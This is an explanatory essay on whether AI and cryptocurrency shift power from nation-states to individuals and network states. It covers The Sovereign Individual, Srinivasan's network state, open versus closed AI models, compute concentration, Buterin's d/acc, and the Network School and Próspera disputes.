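# Will AI shift power from nation-states to individuals and network states?

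## Why would AI move power from states to individuals?

Some libertarian and technology writers expect artificial intelligence (AI), together with cryptocurrency, to let individuals and online communities escape government control. Critics expect AI to strengthen governments, surveillance and the largest technology firms instead.

A nation-state is a government that claims the sole right to use force, tax and make law within a territory, in the name of a people. Exit means moving oneself, one's money or one's business out of a government's reach instead of trying to change that government. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public.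 A person who holds a copy does not need permission from a company or a government to keep using it.

### Falling returns to violence

*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment newsletter editor James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* of London editor William Rees-Mogg, made the case for exit from the nation-state. Their theory, which they call megapolitics, holds that the costs and rewards of violence determine what kind of government a society gets, and that technology, along with climate, topography and microbes, sets those costs and rewards. They argue that people use violence because it is often profitable, whether an army is seizing an oil field or a thug is taking a wallet. When force is most profitable on a large scale, large states win. In their account, gunpowder helped the early modern state consolidate its power, and the printing press later let it issue paper money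 and profit from inflation.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg argue that microprocessors reverse the trend. Wealth that comes out of the ground stays in one place, where governments can find and tax it, but a person who earns a living from ideas can work anywhere and use encryption to hide the income. They point out that a copy of PGP, an early encryption program, cost less than a stockbroker's commission on a hundred shares, yet could conceal a transaction from governments and thieves for years. When people can protect their wealth almost for free but seizing it is still expensive, governments gain less from taxing them by force.

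Governments then have to compete for taxpayers. The book compares this to medieval trade, where a merchant who paid twenty tolls on the way to market could not undersell one who paid four. A government that charges more than its services are worth will lose its best taxpayers to a cheaper one, and will end up treating residents as customers. The winners are the "sovereign individuals" of the title, people whose mobile skills and wealth let them choose which government to deal with. Even in theory, they cannot escape governments completely, because they still have to live somewhere. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments to keep collecting consumption and per-head taxes and, in desperation, to hold rich people to ransom.

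Davidson and Rees-Mogg concluded from this that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent, and that large-scale redistribution of income would collapse with it. They predicted that by 2025 an untaxed economy in cyberspace would have many millions of participants, and that its poor might be those earning under $200,000 a year. They also predicted that private digital money would end inflation, and that heavily indebted countries with separatist movements, such as Canada, Belgium and Italy, would break up early. Provinces would replace nation-states at first, and enclaves resembling medieval city-states would follow. They expected conflict along the way, with organized crime growing and governments turning on the people trying to leave.

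Automation plays a supporting part in Davidson and Rees-Mogg's 1997 theory, which depends mainly on encryption and would be about as plausible without automated agents. They describe "digital servants" that obey whoever controls the computer, and predict a spread of "digital lawyers and cyberdoctors", though the latter phrase ends a passage arguing that politicians cannot stop competition from abroad, such as a Toronto firm hiring its bookkeeper in Budapest or Bangalore. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, highlight another phrase, "low-cost automated agents", which Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected to replace stable jobs. Modern AI would extend the argument, because someone who can do the work of an office with software is less tied to a place, a payroll or a local labour market.

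The economist Glen Weyl (2022) reviewed the book a quarter of a century later in *Sovereign Nonsense* and found that most of its forecasts had failed. Government revenue as a share of national income had hardly moved in the rich world, and governments had just agreed on a global minimum corporate tax. Figures for 24 rich countries since 2005 showed no general decline in how far taxes and transfers reduce inequality. Canada, Belgium and Italy were all intact, and Italy's Northern League, which was supposed to lead the north to secede, had dropped its northern emphasis and become a national party. The book put the downsizing of the nation-state "early in the new millennium" and gave 2025 as a date, so it is hard to argue that its forecasts are late rather than wrong.

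Admirers most often credit the book with foreseeing cryptocurrency. Weyl is right that the "digital gold" it described in 1997 consisted largely of encrypted receipts for actual bullion, while Bitcoin is a claim on nothing outside its own ledger. He is also right that blockchain transactions are comparatively small, totaling between $1 billion and $15 billion a day in early 2022, against roughly $1 trillion a day in dollar foreign exchange. But he overstates the book's prediction when he says that, in nearly every transaction, at least one party would be using a currency that was not legal tender to them. The book predicts this only for "transactions spanning the globe".

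Weyl also objects to the theory itself. He argues that Davidson and Rees-Mogg treat the state as a seller of protection and leave out the public goods that markets supply badly, such as the research funding that produced the internet. If residents value those goods, a government can charge them well above the price of protection before they leave. He adds that Davidson and Rees-Mogg did not understand the physical infrastructure that the online economy depends on, and never considered that AI might centralize power. That last omission matters most here, because an AI agent running in someone else's data centre may not make its user more independent.

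### From online community to recognized state

Weyl lists Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, among the book's followers. Srinivasan (2022), in *The Network State*, keeps the idea of exit but changes who leaves. His short definition begins with "a highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective action". This community pools money to buy territory around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition from existing states. A longer definition adds a moral innovation, a sense of national consciousness, a recognized founder, an integrated cryptocurrency and a government that rests on consent. He sets out seven steps for getting there:

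1. A founder starts a "startup society", an online community with larger ambitions. Anyone may do this, and the founder's legitimacy depends on whether people choose to follow.
2. The members form a "network union" that can act together, for instance by buying in bulk or bargaining with companies and governments.
3. They begin to meet in person, for longer and longer periods, and build an internal economy in cryptocurrency.
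4. They crowdfund apartments, houses and even towns.
5. They connect these places online into a "network archipelago", open to holders of a cryptographic passport.
6. They run a census on a blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can audit, to prove how many people, how much income and how much property they have.
7. They negotiate for recognition by at least one existing government, and gain sovereignty gradually from there.

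Srinivasan imagines a network state with 1.7 million people, more than $157 billion in annual income and 136 million square metres of property. Those figures work out to roughly $92,000 and 80 square metres per person, which suggests a population of well-paid professionals living in apartments. Elsewhere he sets a higher target of five million people and thousands of square miles. He argues that such numbers should be enough because most countries are small. Of the 193 sovereign states the United Nations recognizes, 20 percent have fewer than one million people and 55 percent have fewer than ten million.

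The last step, diplomatic recognition, is the weak one. Srinivasan supports it by analogy with Bitcoin, which first grew in value, then appeared on financial terminals beside ordinary stocks, and in 2021 became legal tender in El Salvador. But a data company gives up nothing by listing a coin, while a government that recognizes a network state endorses a claim to sovereignty over homes inside other countries, whose governments are likely to object. Until those governments give way, their police, courts and tax offices have the same authority over a crowdfunded apartment as over any other home.

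The two books therefore give individuals and existing states different roles. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's ideal individual is a customer who chooses among governments and owes them nothing beyond the contract, while Srinivasan's is a member who joins a cause, follows a founder, and shows continuing support by staying. The 1997 book also discusses groups, including virtual communities with their own laws and the Knights of Malta, a religious order that issues passports, but in its account individual wealth drives the process. Srinivasan's plan also requires the system of states to survive, since his communities seek admission to it and ultimately to the United Nations.

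### Many models instead of one

Srinivasan does not mention AI in his definition of a network state or in the seven steps. He discusses it in a separate essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The title refers to a world in which rival groups have many comparably strong models, rather than one with a single all-powerful model. He says this has already happened, as models from many factions have converged on similar abilities, with no large gap between the best and the rest. He expects a balance of power among combinations of humans and AI, with no single system able to dominate everyone.

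He gives three reasons for thinking that AI decentralizes power: there are many AI companies, the right tools let a small team do much more, and good open models keep coming out. Whether the evidence still supports the first and third is a separate question, since there can be many AI companies but only a few owners of compute. The second rests on his view that AI is "amplified intelligence". He argues that it helps people in proportion to their own ability, because a human must still write the instructions and check the output, and the model only does the work in between. That description is out of date, because by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Better agents support his case by making small teams more capable, but they also weaken his reason for thinking that the human stays in charge of the AI.

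He argues that cryptography limits what AI can do. A model can defeat the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, he writes, but it cannot fake a balance on a blockchain or solve the equations behind a cipher. He calls this limit provable, which overstates it. The ciphers in common use rest on problems that mathematicians assume to be hard, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Another of his ten points is that "killer AI" already exists in the form of drones and that every country is pursuing it. In a theory where the returns to violence decide who governs, cheap autonomous weapons in the hands of states are a serious argument against a shift of power to individuals.

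Srinivasan never mentions network states in the essay. The only explicit link between the two works is cryptocurrency, which a network state uses for its economy and census and which Srinivasan presents as the thing AI cannot counterfeit. Readers have to infer that AI could let a community of a few thousand run services that now require a civil service, or that open-weight models would let it keep using AI if a hostile government cut off access to commercial models. Both inferences are reasonable, but the essay also supports one that is less favorable to network states. If AI can pass for a person online, a census on a blockchain can prove that coins exist but not that each account belongs to a human being, which makes the sixth step harder.

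### "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist"

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, admires *The Sovereign Individual* but draws the opposite conclusion about AI. Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals* reports that he says he read the book just before starting PayPal in 1999. At a Stanford debate between Thiel and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on January 31, 2018, the historian Niall Ferguson asked what could be done about authoritarian governments that use technology against freedom. Thiel replied that technology contains forces of centralization and decentralization, and that "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018).

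Thiel (2019) explained his reasoning the next year in the *2019 Wriston Lecture* at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. He recalled that PayPal began as "a libertarian revolution against all central banks" and said that Bitcoin still had some of that potential. He contrasted this with a story of AI, big data, centralized databases and surveillance, in which an all-seeing eye watches everyone at all times. The lecture's theme was scale, and he argued that a technology can change in kind as it grows. In another talk from 2019, Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he suggested that there might yet be a swing back towards decentralization and privacy.

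The most developed version is Thiel's preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, dated January 6, 2020. He writes that Davidson and Rees-Mogg's biggest oversight was the rise of China, which built its own information age under firm state control and crushed Hong Kong, the city they had held up as a model for the future. Thiel connects this to the "calculation problem", the economists' argument that central planners cannot gather and process enough information to run an economy. He says AI could in theory solve this problem, an idea the historian Yuval Noah Harari has also put forward. He adds that strong cryptography works against central control, and that the future may lie somewhere between the two. Thiel repeated the claim after ChatGPT appeared, in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023), an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, though he granted that technology is in some ways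 neutral and that much depends on how people use it.

Thiel's and Srinivasan's claims conflict less than their slogans do, because Thiel is talking about what an organization can do with AI once it holds data on a whole population, while Srinivasan is talking about who can get a capable model. A country could easily have good models on every laptop and a government that reads every message. Evidence that AI is spreading would therefore not by itself refute Thiel, nor would evidence of better surveillance refute Srinivasan.

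Thiel has invested in both AI and crypto. Gane and Burrows, sociologists at the universities of Warwick and Bristol, note that he backed OpenAI and built Palantir on AI while professing sympathy for crypto. They cite Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build a platform for US immigration enforcement. In their view, his distinction between AI and crypto is more provocation than analysis. Yet the contracts fit the distinction fairly well, because if AI favours large central institutions, one would expect the profits to come from selling it to governments. The investments do call into question his commitment to the libertarian side, a point Weyl had already made about Palantir and Facebook.

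Gane and Burrows's larger claim is that the 1997 book is a programme rather than a forecast. They argue that it teaches people with mobile capital to escape the obligations democracy places on them, especially taxes, and leaves those obligations to everyone tied to a place. On this reading, the book's failed predictions matter less, because a programme can succeed by persuading the right people. They add that the movement around the book opposes democratic accountability more than it opposes government, which would explain how the book's admirers can denounce the state and also sell to it. Gane and Burrows acknowledge that they trace shared ideas and do not show that the book caused anyone's decisions. Their examples also complicate the idea of exit, since a company that relies partly on public contracts needs a state that can still collect taxes.

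## Does AI spread widely or stay with a few firms?

Other technology writers expected AI to decentralize power before Srinivasan did. They argue more generally that competition spreads any useful technology unless someone in authority stops it.

### Competition against central control

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. VentureBeat reported that it defends capitalism as much as technology. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy needs is spread across millions of buyers and sellers. He argues that markets prevent monopolies because unhappy customers leave. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, and everyone else gets the rest.

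Nordhaus's figure only weakly supports the description of technology as "a liberating force" in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). The figure is an average for the American economy, and it measures money. A company could pass on 98 percent of a model's value to its users and still decide who may use the model and for what.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes central control of it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name "Beff Jezos", set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). He borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Verdon treats companies and states as competing organisms, and infers that a civilization adapts best when they are free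 to experiment. He argues that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that a hierarchy fails when the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed.

Verdon also argues that a government with total surveillance would still plan badly, because it would have to reduce what it saw to terms humans can understand. This responds to Thiel's suggestion that AI might solve the calculation problem, but the argument is weaker if an AI does the planning and doesn't need the information simplified.

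In a footnote, Verdon welcomes network states as separate governments competing for members and capital. But selection reduces the variety it depends on, and Verdon does not explain what would keep a market competitive once one firm had won. His goal is for civilization to capture more energy and grow, not for individuals to become independent, and he says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

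### Meta's open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more practical argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), published alongside the company's Llama 3.1 models. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook proprietary versions of Unix. He argued that developers who hold a model's weights (its trained parameters) can retrain it for their own purposes, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. He acknowledged that Meta had its own interest in open models, because Apple's rules had limited what it could build on phones and it did not rely on selling access to models for revenue.

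Zuckerberg also said that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On safety, he argued that large institutions could restrain small bad actors by running the same models on more computers. This argument holds only if large institutions keep their advantage over individuals, which a sovereign individual hopes to escape.

A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded about open-sourcing Meta's models, citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). In April 2026 Meta kept the weights of its first Muse Spark model closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). That August Zuckerberg again argued for openness in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. On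 the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a licence that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) called "permissive".

Meta announced the larger release in October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each small piece of text, so it can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta by then also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Meta still gives away strong models, but it no longer gives away its best one as it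 did in 2024.

### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best public closed models by some months. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. Western companies also release open models. The Paris company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), and Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1.

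The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent but cost ten times as much. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo fails more than twice as often as Opus 5.5, but a programmer could run it several times for the price of one Opus attempt and keep a version that works. The gap therefore matters most where mistakes are hard to spot. Anthropic also has a stronger model than Opus 5.5, so the gap between Ergo and Anthropic's best is wider than these figures show.

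Open models keep up partly through distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese firms that distil American models. ABC News reported that Zuckerberg wants the practice protected, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If governments and closed developers block distillation, open models could fall further behind.

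The lag also covers only models that companies have released. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

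The exclusive period lasted only about two months, but one company decided who got the head start and which abilities the public would get afterwards. Hacking and computer defence are among the abilities that matter most to anyone who hopes to protect money and messages from a government by technical means.

### Cheaper AI and relative power

Falling prices are the best evidence that AI spreads. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

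If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $590 in two years ($100,000 ÷ 13²). Suppose a household can spend $590 on AI and a large organization can spend 10,000 times as much, or $5.9 million.

| | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one task | $100,000 | about $590 |
| Tasks the household can buy | 0.006 | 1 |
| Tasks the organization can buy | 59 | 10,000 |
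| Organization's advantage | 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

The household can now afford something that only an organization could before, but its position relative to the organization has not changed. Someone who wants a contract translated or a small business's accounts done is better off anyway, because they have no opponent. Relative position matters in a lawsuit, a financial market or a cyberattack, where the other side's costs have fallen too.

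The fixed ratio of 10,000 to 1 overstates the organization's advantage in one respect, because its ten-thousandth task is probably worth less to it than the household's first task is to the household. But the ratio also leaves out an advantage the organization has. As the price of a given level of performance falls, the organization can spend its savings on a newer model that the household cannot afford.

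Davidson and Rees-Mogg's theory holds only if protecting assets becomes cheap while seizing them stays expensive. Falling AI prices make both cheaper, so they do not by themselves favour the individual.

### What small teams can do

Programming is a good test of Srinivasan's claim that small teams can now do far more, because AI is especially good at it and researchers can count the results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A plausible explanation is that someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users, and that users have no more time than before to try new software.

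Figures on company formation are more encouraging but less direct. Carta, which keeps ownership records for American start-ups, found in its *Solo Founders Report* (2025) that the share of new start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24 percent in 2019 to about 36 percent in the first half of 2025. This is consistent with AI making it easier to start a company alone, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the comparison starts before today's AI tools existed. It also doesn't count one-person firms, since a single founder may still hire dozens of people. Neither source suggests that small teams have begun to displace large firms.

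### Who owns the inputs

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the largest firms can profit whichever model wins. They own the cloud services that start-ups rent, hold data from their existing products, and can add AI to software people already use. A start-up with a better model may still have to pay one of them for computing and go through another to reach customers. Meta has a similar advantage in its advertising revenue, which was $59.36 billion in one quarter and pays for the computing behind Zuckerberg's plans, according to PPC Land.

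In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the AI developers to spend a large share of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Part of the money therefore returned to the investor as revenue, and the developer became more dependent on one supplier.

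In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that open models still leave AI with a few firms. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But few organizations can pay for the data, labour and compute needed to train a competitive one, and outsiders who improve an open model may be doing free work for the company that released it. Muse Glimmer is open in this limited sense. Its users can alter the model but do not get everything used to build it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

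The critics make a stronger case about who can build models than about who can use them. A person can run Muse Spark Open at home without a cloud provider but cannot train its successor. Because an old model loses value as rivals and attackers get better ones, that person stays independent only as long as some company keeps giving new models away.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman see concentration in chips, cloud services and models. They propose remedies that governments have used on railways and utilities: barring firms from owning several layers of the industry, requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms, and building public alternatives. These remedies pose a problem for advocates of exit, because each needs a government strong enough to impose it on some of the world's richest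 companies.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson support the critics with examples from history. They argue that new technology does not automatically raise living standards for most people, because those with power choose what to build and how to use it. Better farming in medieval Europe paid for cathedrals while peasants stayed poor, and the cotton gin made American planters rich and entrenched slavery. British factory workers' wages did not clearly rise for decades, until workers had organized and won political rights and new industries were creating more jobs for them. On this view, cheap models will help ordinary people only if unions, voters or other groups can influence what companies build.

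Advocates of open models reply that distributing the technology is a way of distributing power. Zuckerberg argues that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their success would favour institutions over individuals. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, is less confident. He accepts that scaling favours ever larger data centres and worries that concentration could be the "default path", but he thinks people, institutions and legislators can still choose who will be in charge.

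Open models also let customers switch if a closed supplier raises its prices or changes its rules. This gives customers bargaining power even when the open model is somewhat worse, and the critics tend to undervalue it. It would not satisfy Acemoglu and Johnson, because being able to change suppliers is different from having a say in what they build.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and the critics' fear of concentrated power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without relying on a central authority.

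His examples include air filtering, fast disease tests, vaccines with open designs, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He favours countering false information with prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He also wants more secure computer hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing anything else. A person could use one to show that they are a unique citizen of some country without disclosing their name. Such proofs could help a network state show that its members are real people, though they would depend on passports from existing states.

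Buterin's reasoning resembles megapolitics. He credits Switzerland's decentralized government partly to its mountains, which make it hard to invade, and thinks technology can have a similar effect. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected microprocessors to favour the individual automatically, while Buterin thinks people have to choose to build the defences.

Buterin fears centralized AI because it removes old limits on rulers. Rulers could not watch everyone, as in the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away," and they had to rely on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Buterin observes that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar methods could let a political elite of 500 control a country. Robot armies would also free rulers from relying on human soldiers.

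He is also doubtful about polytheistic AI, because he has seen how much effort it takes to keep a system decentralized. Ethereum's supporters had to campaign to reduce one program's share of the network from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead too quickly for a campaign like that to work. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks many rival AIs are more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware grows slowly, and weaker AIs can form coalitions against a leader. Millidge warns that competition among many AIs could still erode human values.

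Buterin calls d/acc a more selective "subspecies" of e/acc, but he would accept rules that e/acc rejects. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that spreading AI without strengthening defences might prevent one dictatorship but would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone seizing permanent power by promising protection. He would therefore make AI users, and in some cases the companies behind the AI, legally liable for harm. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks.

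If liability were not enough, Buterin would support cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard for a military to exempt itself. Each body could therefore veto most of the world's AI, which is a lot of central power for an advocate of decentralization to propose. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap because he expects laptops to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can about five years later. There may be less than five years to build the defences, since prices are falling 13-fold a year and a model like Muse Spark Open already runs on two desktop computers.

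## Can people and their money get beyond a state's reach?

Whoever controls AI, the people who use it still have to live somewhere and keep their money somewhere. Governments have already responded to attempts to move people or money beyond their reach, including a territorial attempt by Srinivasan himself.

### The Network School

Srinivasan founded the Network School in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a development on a man-made island in the Malaysian state of Johor, about an hour from Singapore. *No Country for Tech Bros* (Venis, 2026) reports that Chinese and Malaysian firms had planned to spend $100 billion there on a city for 700,000 people, but the project stalled after they had spent about $5 billion. The school was part start-up incubator, part residence and part self-improvement retreat. A stay cost from about $1,500 a month, and the school grew from a first cohort of 128 people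 to several hundred guests at a time (CTech, *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*, 2026). The school roughly matches the third step of Srinivasan's seven-step plan, in which an online community starts to meet in person.

In July 2026, social media users alleged that the school was helping Israelis enter Malaysia, which has no diplomatic relations with Israel. Some also called Srinivasan's book a threat to Malaysian sovereignty. Immigration officers inspected the school and found that its members had valid travel documents, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). Malaysia bars entry on an Israeli passport without special permission, but an Israeli citizen who enters on another country's passport breaks no law.

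The city council closed the school anyway, on different grounds. The Straits Times' *Network School in Forest City ordered to cease operations* (2026) lists them: the company had no business licence for one unit, used another for activities its office licence did not cover, and put up a signboard that did not match the approved design. The council revoked its licences and ordered it to stop all activity from July 22. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, supported the decision and said no company could be placed "above the sovereignty of the country's laws". Some members went home early, according to CNA's *'Hopes dashed'* (2026).

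Given the timing, licences and a signboard were probably not the only reasons for the shutdown. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg's theory depends on how much money and effort a government needs to use force, and here it needed very little. Local officials used trade by-laws to shut down a community of several hundred people within ten days of their first inspection.

The school has since moved to Kazakhstan. In October Fernandez (2026), in *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán*, described a plan for communities there with housing, training, jobs and blockchain technology. Kemelova (2026), in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*, reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Srinivasan on November 4 and welcomed the launch of a branch in Astana, the capital. They discussed technology and education, and Tokayev thanked Srinivasan for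 investing in an AI film festival. Most start-up societies get less official attention than a meeting with a president. Still, Tokayev was welcoming a foreign investor who could help with his technology policy, not recognizing a new state.

### Próspera

A charter city is a zone that a host state allows to have its own laws and administration. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to build one, and it got much further than the Network School before Honduras turned against it.

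Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to Próspera, traces the law behind it to 2011, when the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow charter cities of the kind promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. That December Congress removed four judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution again to create a similar type of zone, called a ZEDE after its Spanish initials. Próspera became the first ZEDE to open, almost seven years after Congress passed the detailed ZEDE law. Its backers include venture capital funds led by Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

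Opposition to the zones helped Xiomara Castro win the presidency in 2021, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. That December the company behind Próspera brought a claim against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body, arguing that the state had promised it decades of legal stability. The claim is for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual GDP at the time. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

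Próspera stayed open, and in June 2026 it was still consolidating its hold on its land in Roatán while the arbitration went ahead, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). By then Honduras had a president from the National Party, which had created the zones. The new government has been friendlier to foreign investors, and on August 16 Honduras rejoined ICSID, which it had left in 2024 (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026). But the government has not restored the zones, which "remain legally void" (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026).

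The dispute got worse in September 2026, when Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, reported that the Honduran state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with the zone. Instead, his office filed a criminal complaint accusing two people of treason and of usurping public functions. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reported that the arbitrators planned to visit in October to inspect what the investors had built. Próspera responded to the complaint by asking for talks with the government and civil society, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

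Próspera has survived for more than four years since Honduras's Congress repealed the law it operated under, which is longer than the Network School lasted in Malaysia. Advocates of exit can fairly count that as a success. The threat of a very large award probably helped, but that threat comes from treaties that governments signed and a tribunal that governments set up. Investment tribunals also normally award money, so a win could make Honduran taxpayers compensate the investors without restoring the zone's legal powers.

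### Who makes the zones

In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), the historian Quinn Slobodian describes thousands of special zones around the world where ordinary taxes and regulations do not apply, and the market radicals who hope to use them to escape democracy. He argues that states create and protect these zones. Hong Kong, the libertarians' favourite example, was a British colony whose officials did not have to answer to voters. Singapore's government owns most of the land and houses most of the population. In Ciskei, a "homeland" that apartheid South Africa created for Black people, libertarians praised the low taxes while the South African government subsidized the factories and local police suppressed trade unions.

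Próspera fits his account well, since it began with a constitutional amendment and a purge of judges. So do the "Freedom Cities" that Donald Trump proposed in 2023, which would be special economic zones on federal land in the United States. Their supporters still need the state, so they have been drafting plans and flying to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, to win him over. Próspera's head of growth told Venis in 2025 that supporters hoped to have legislation drafted by the end of that year, but in September 2026 Venis still described the cities only as proposed.

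Slobodian's argument is weaker as a prediction. A government can create something that it later finds expensive to abolish, as Honduras has discovered.

Advocates of network states also reply that a community with sites in many countries doesn't depend on any one of them. Srinivasan's "network archipelago" is designed for this, and the move from Malaysia to Kazakhstan shows it can work. Suppose a community has five sites in five countries, and each government has a 10 percent chance of closing its site in a given year. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all five sites close that year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one closes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

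Spreading out therefore protects the organization much better than it protects the people living at any one site. A family that has bought an apartment, put its children in a local school and started a business can't move on as easily as a guest who has paid for a month in a hotel. The later steps of Srinivasan's plan require people to buy property, so his communities would become easier to hurt as they grew. Governments also may not decide independently, because one scandal or a request from a powerful country could turn several against the same community.

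In *What do I think about network states?* (2022), Vitalik Buterin was more sympathetic to the idea than Slobodian was. He liked that Srinivasan was interested in communities and not only in individuals, and he thought people should have more room to try new ways of living together. Some habits are hard to keep alone, and a person who wants to give up sugar will find it easier in a town where nobody sells it. He thought people could find this attractive without sharing Srinivasan's view of world politics.

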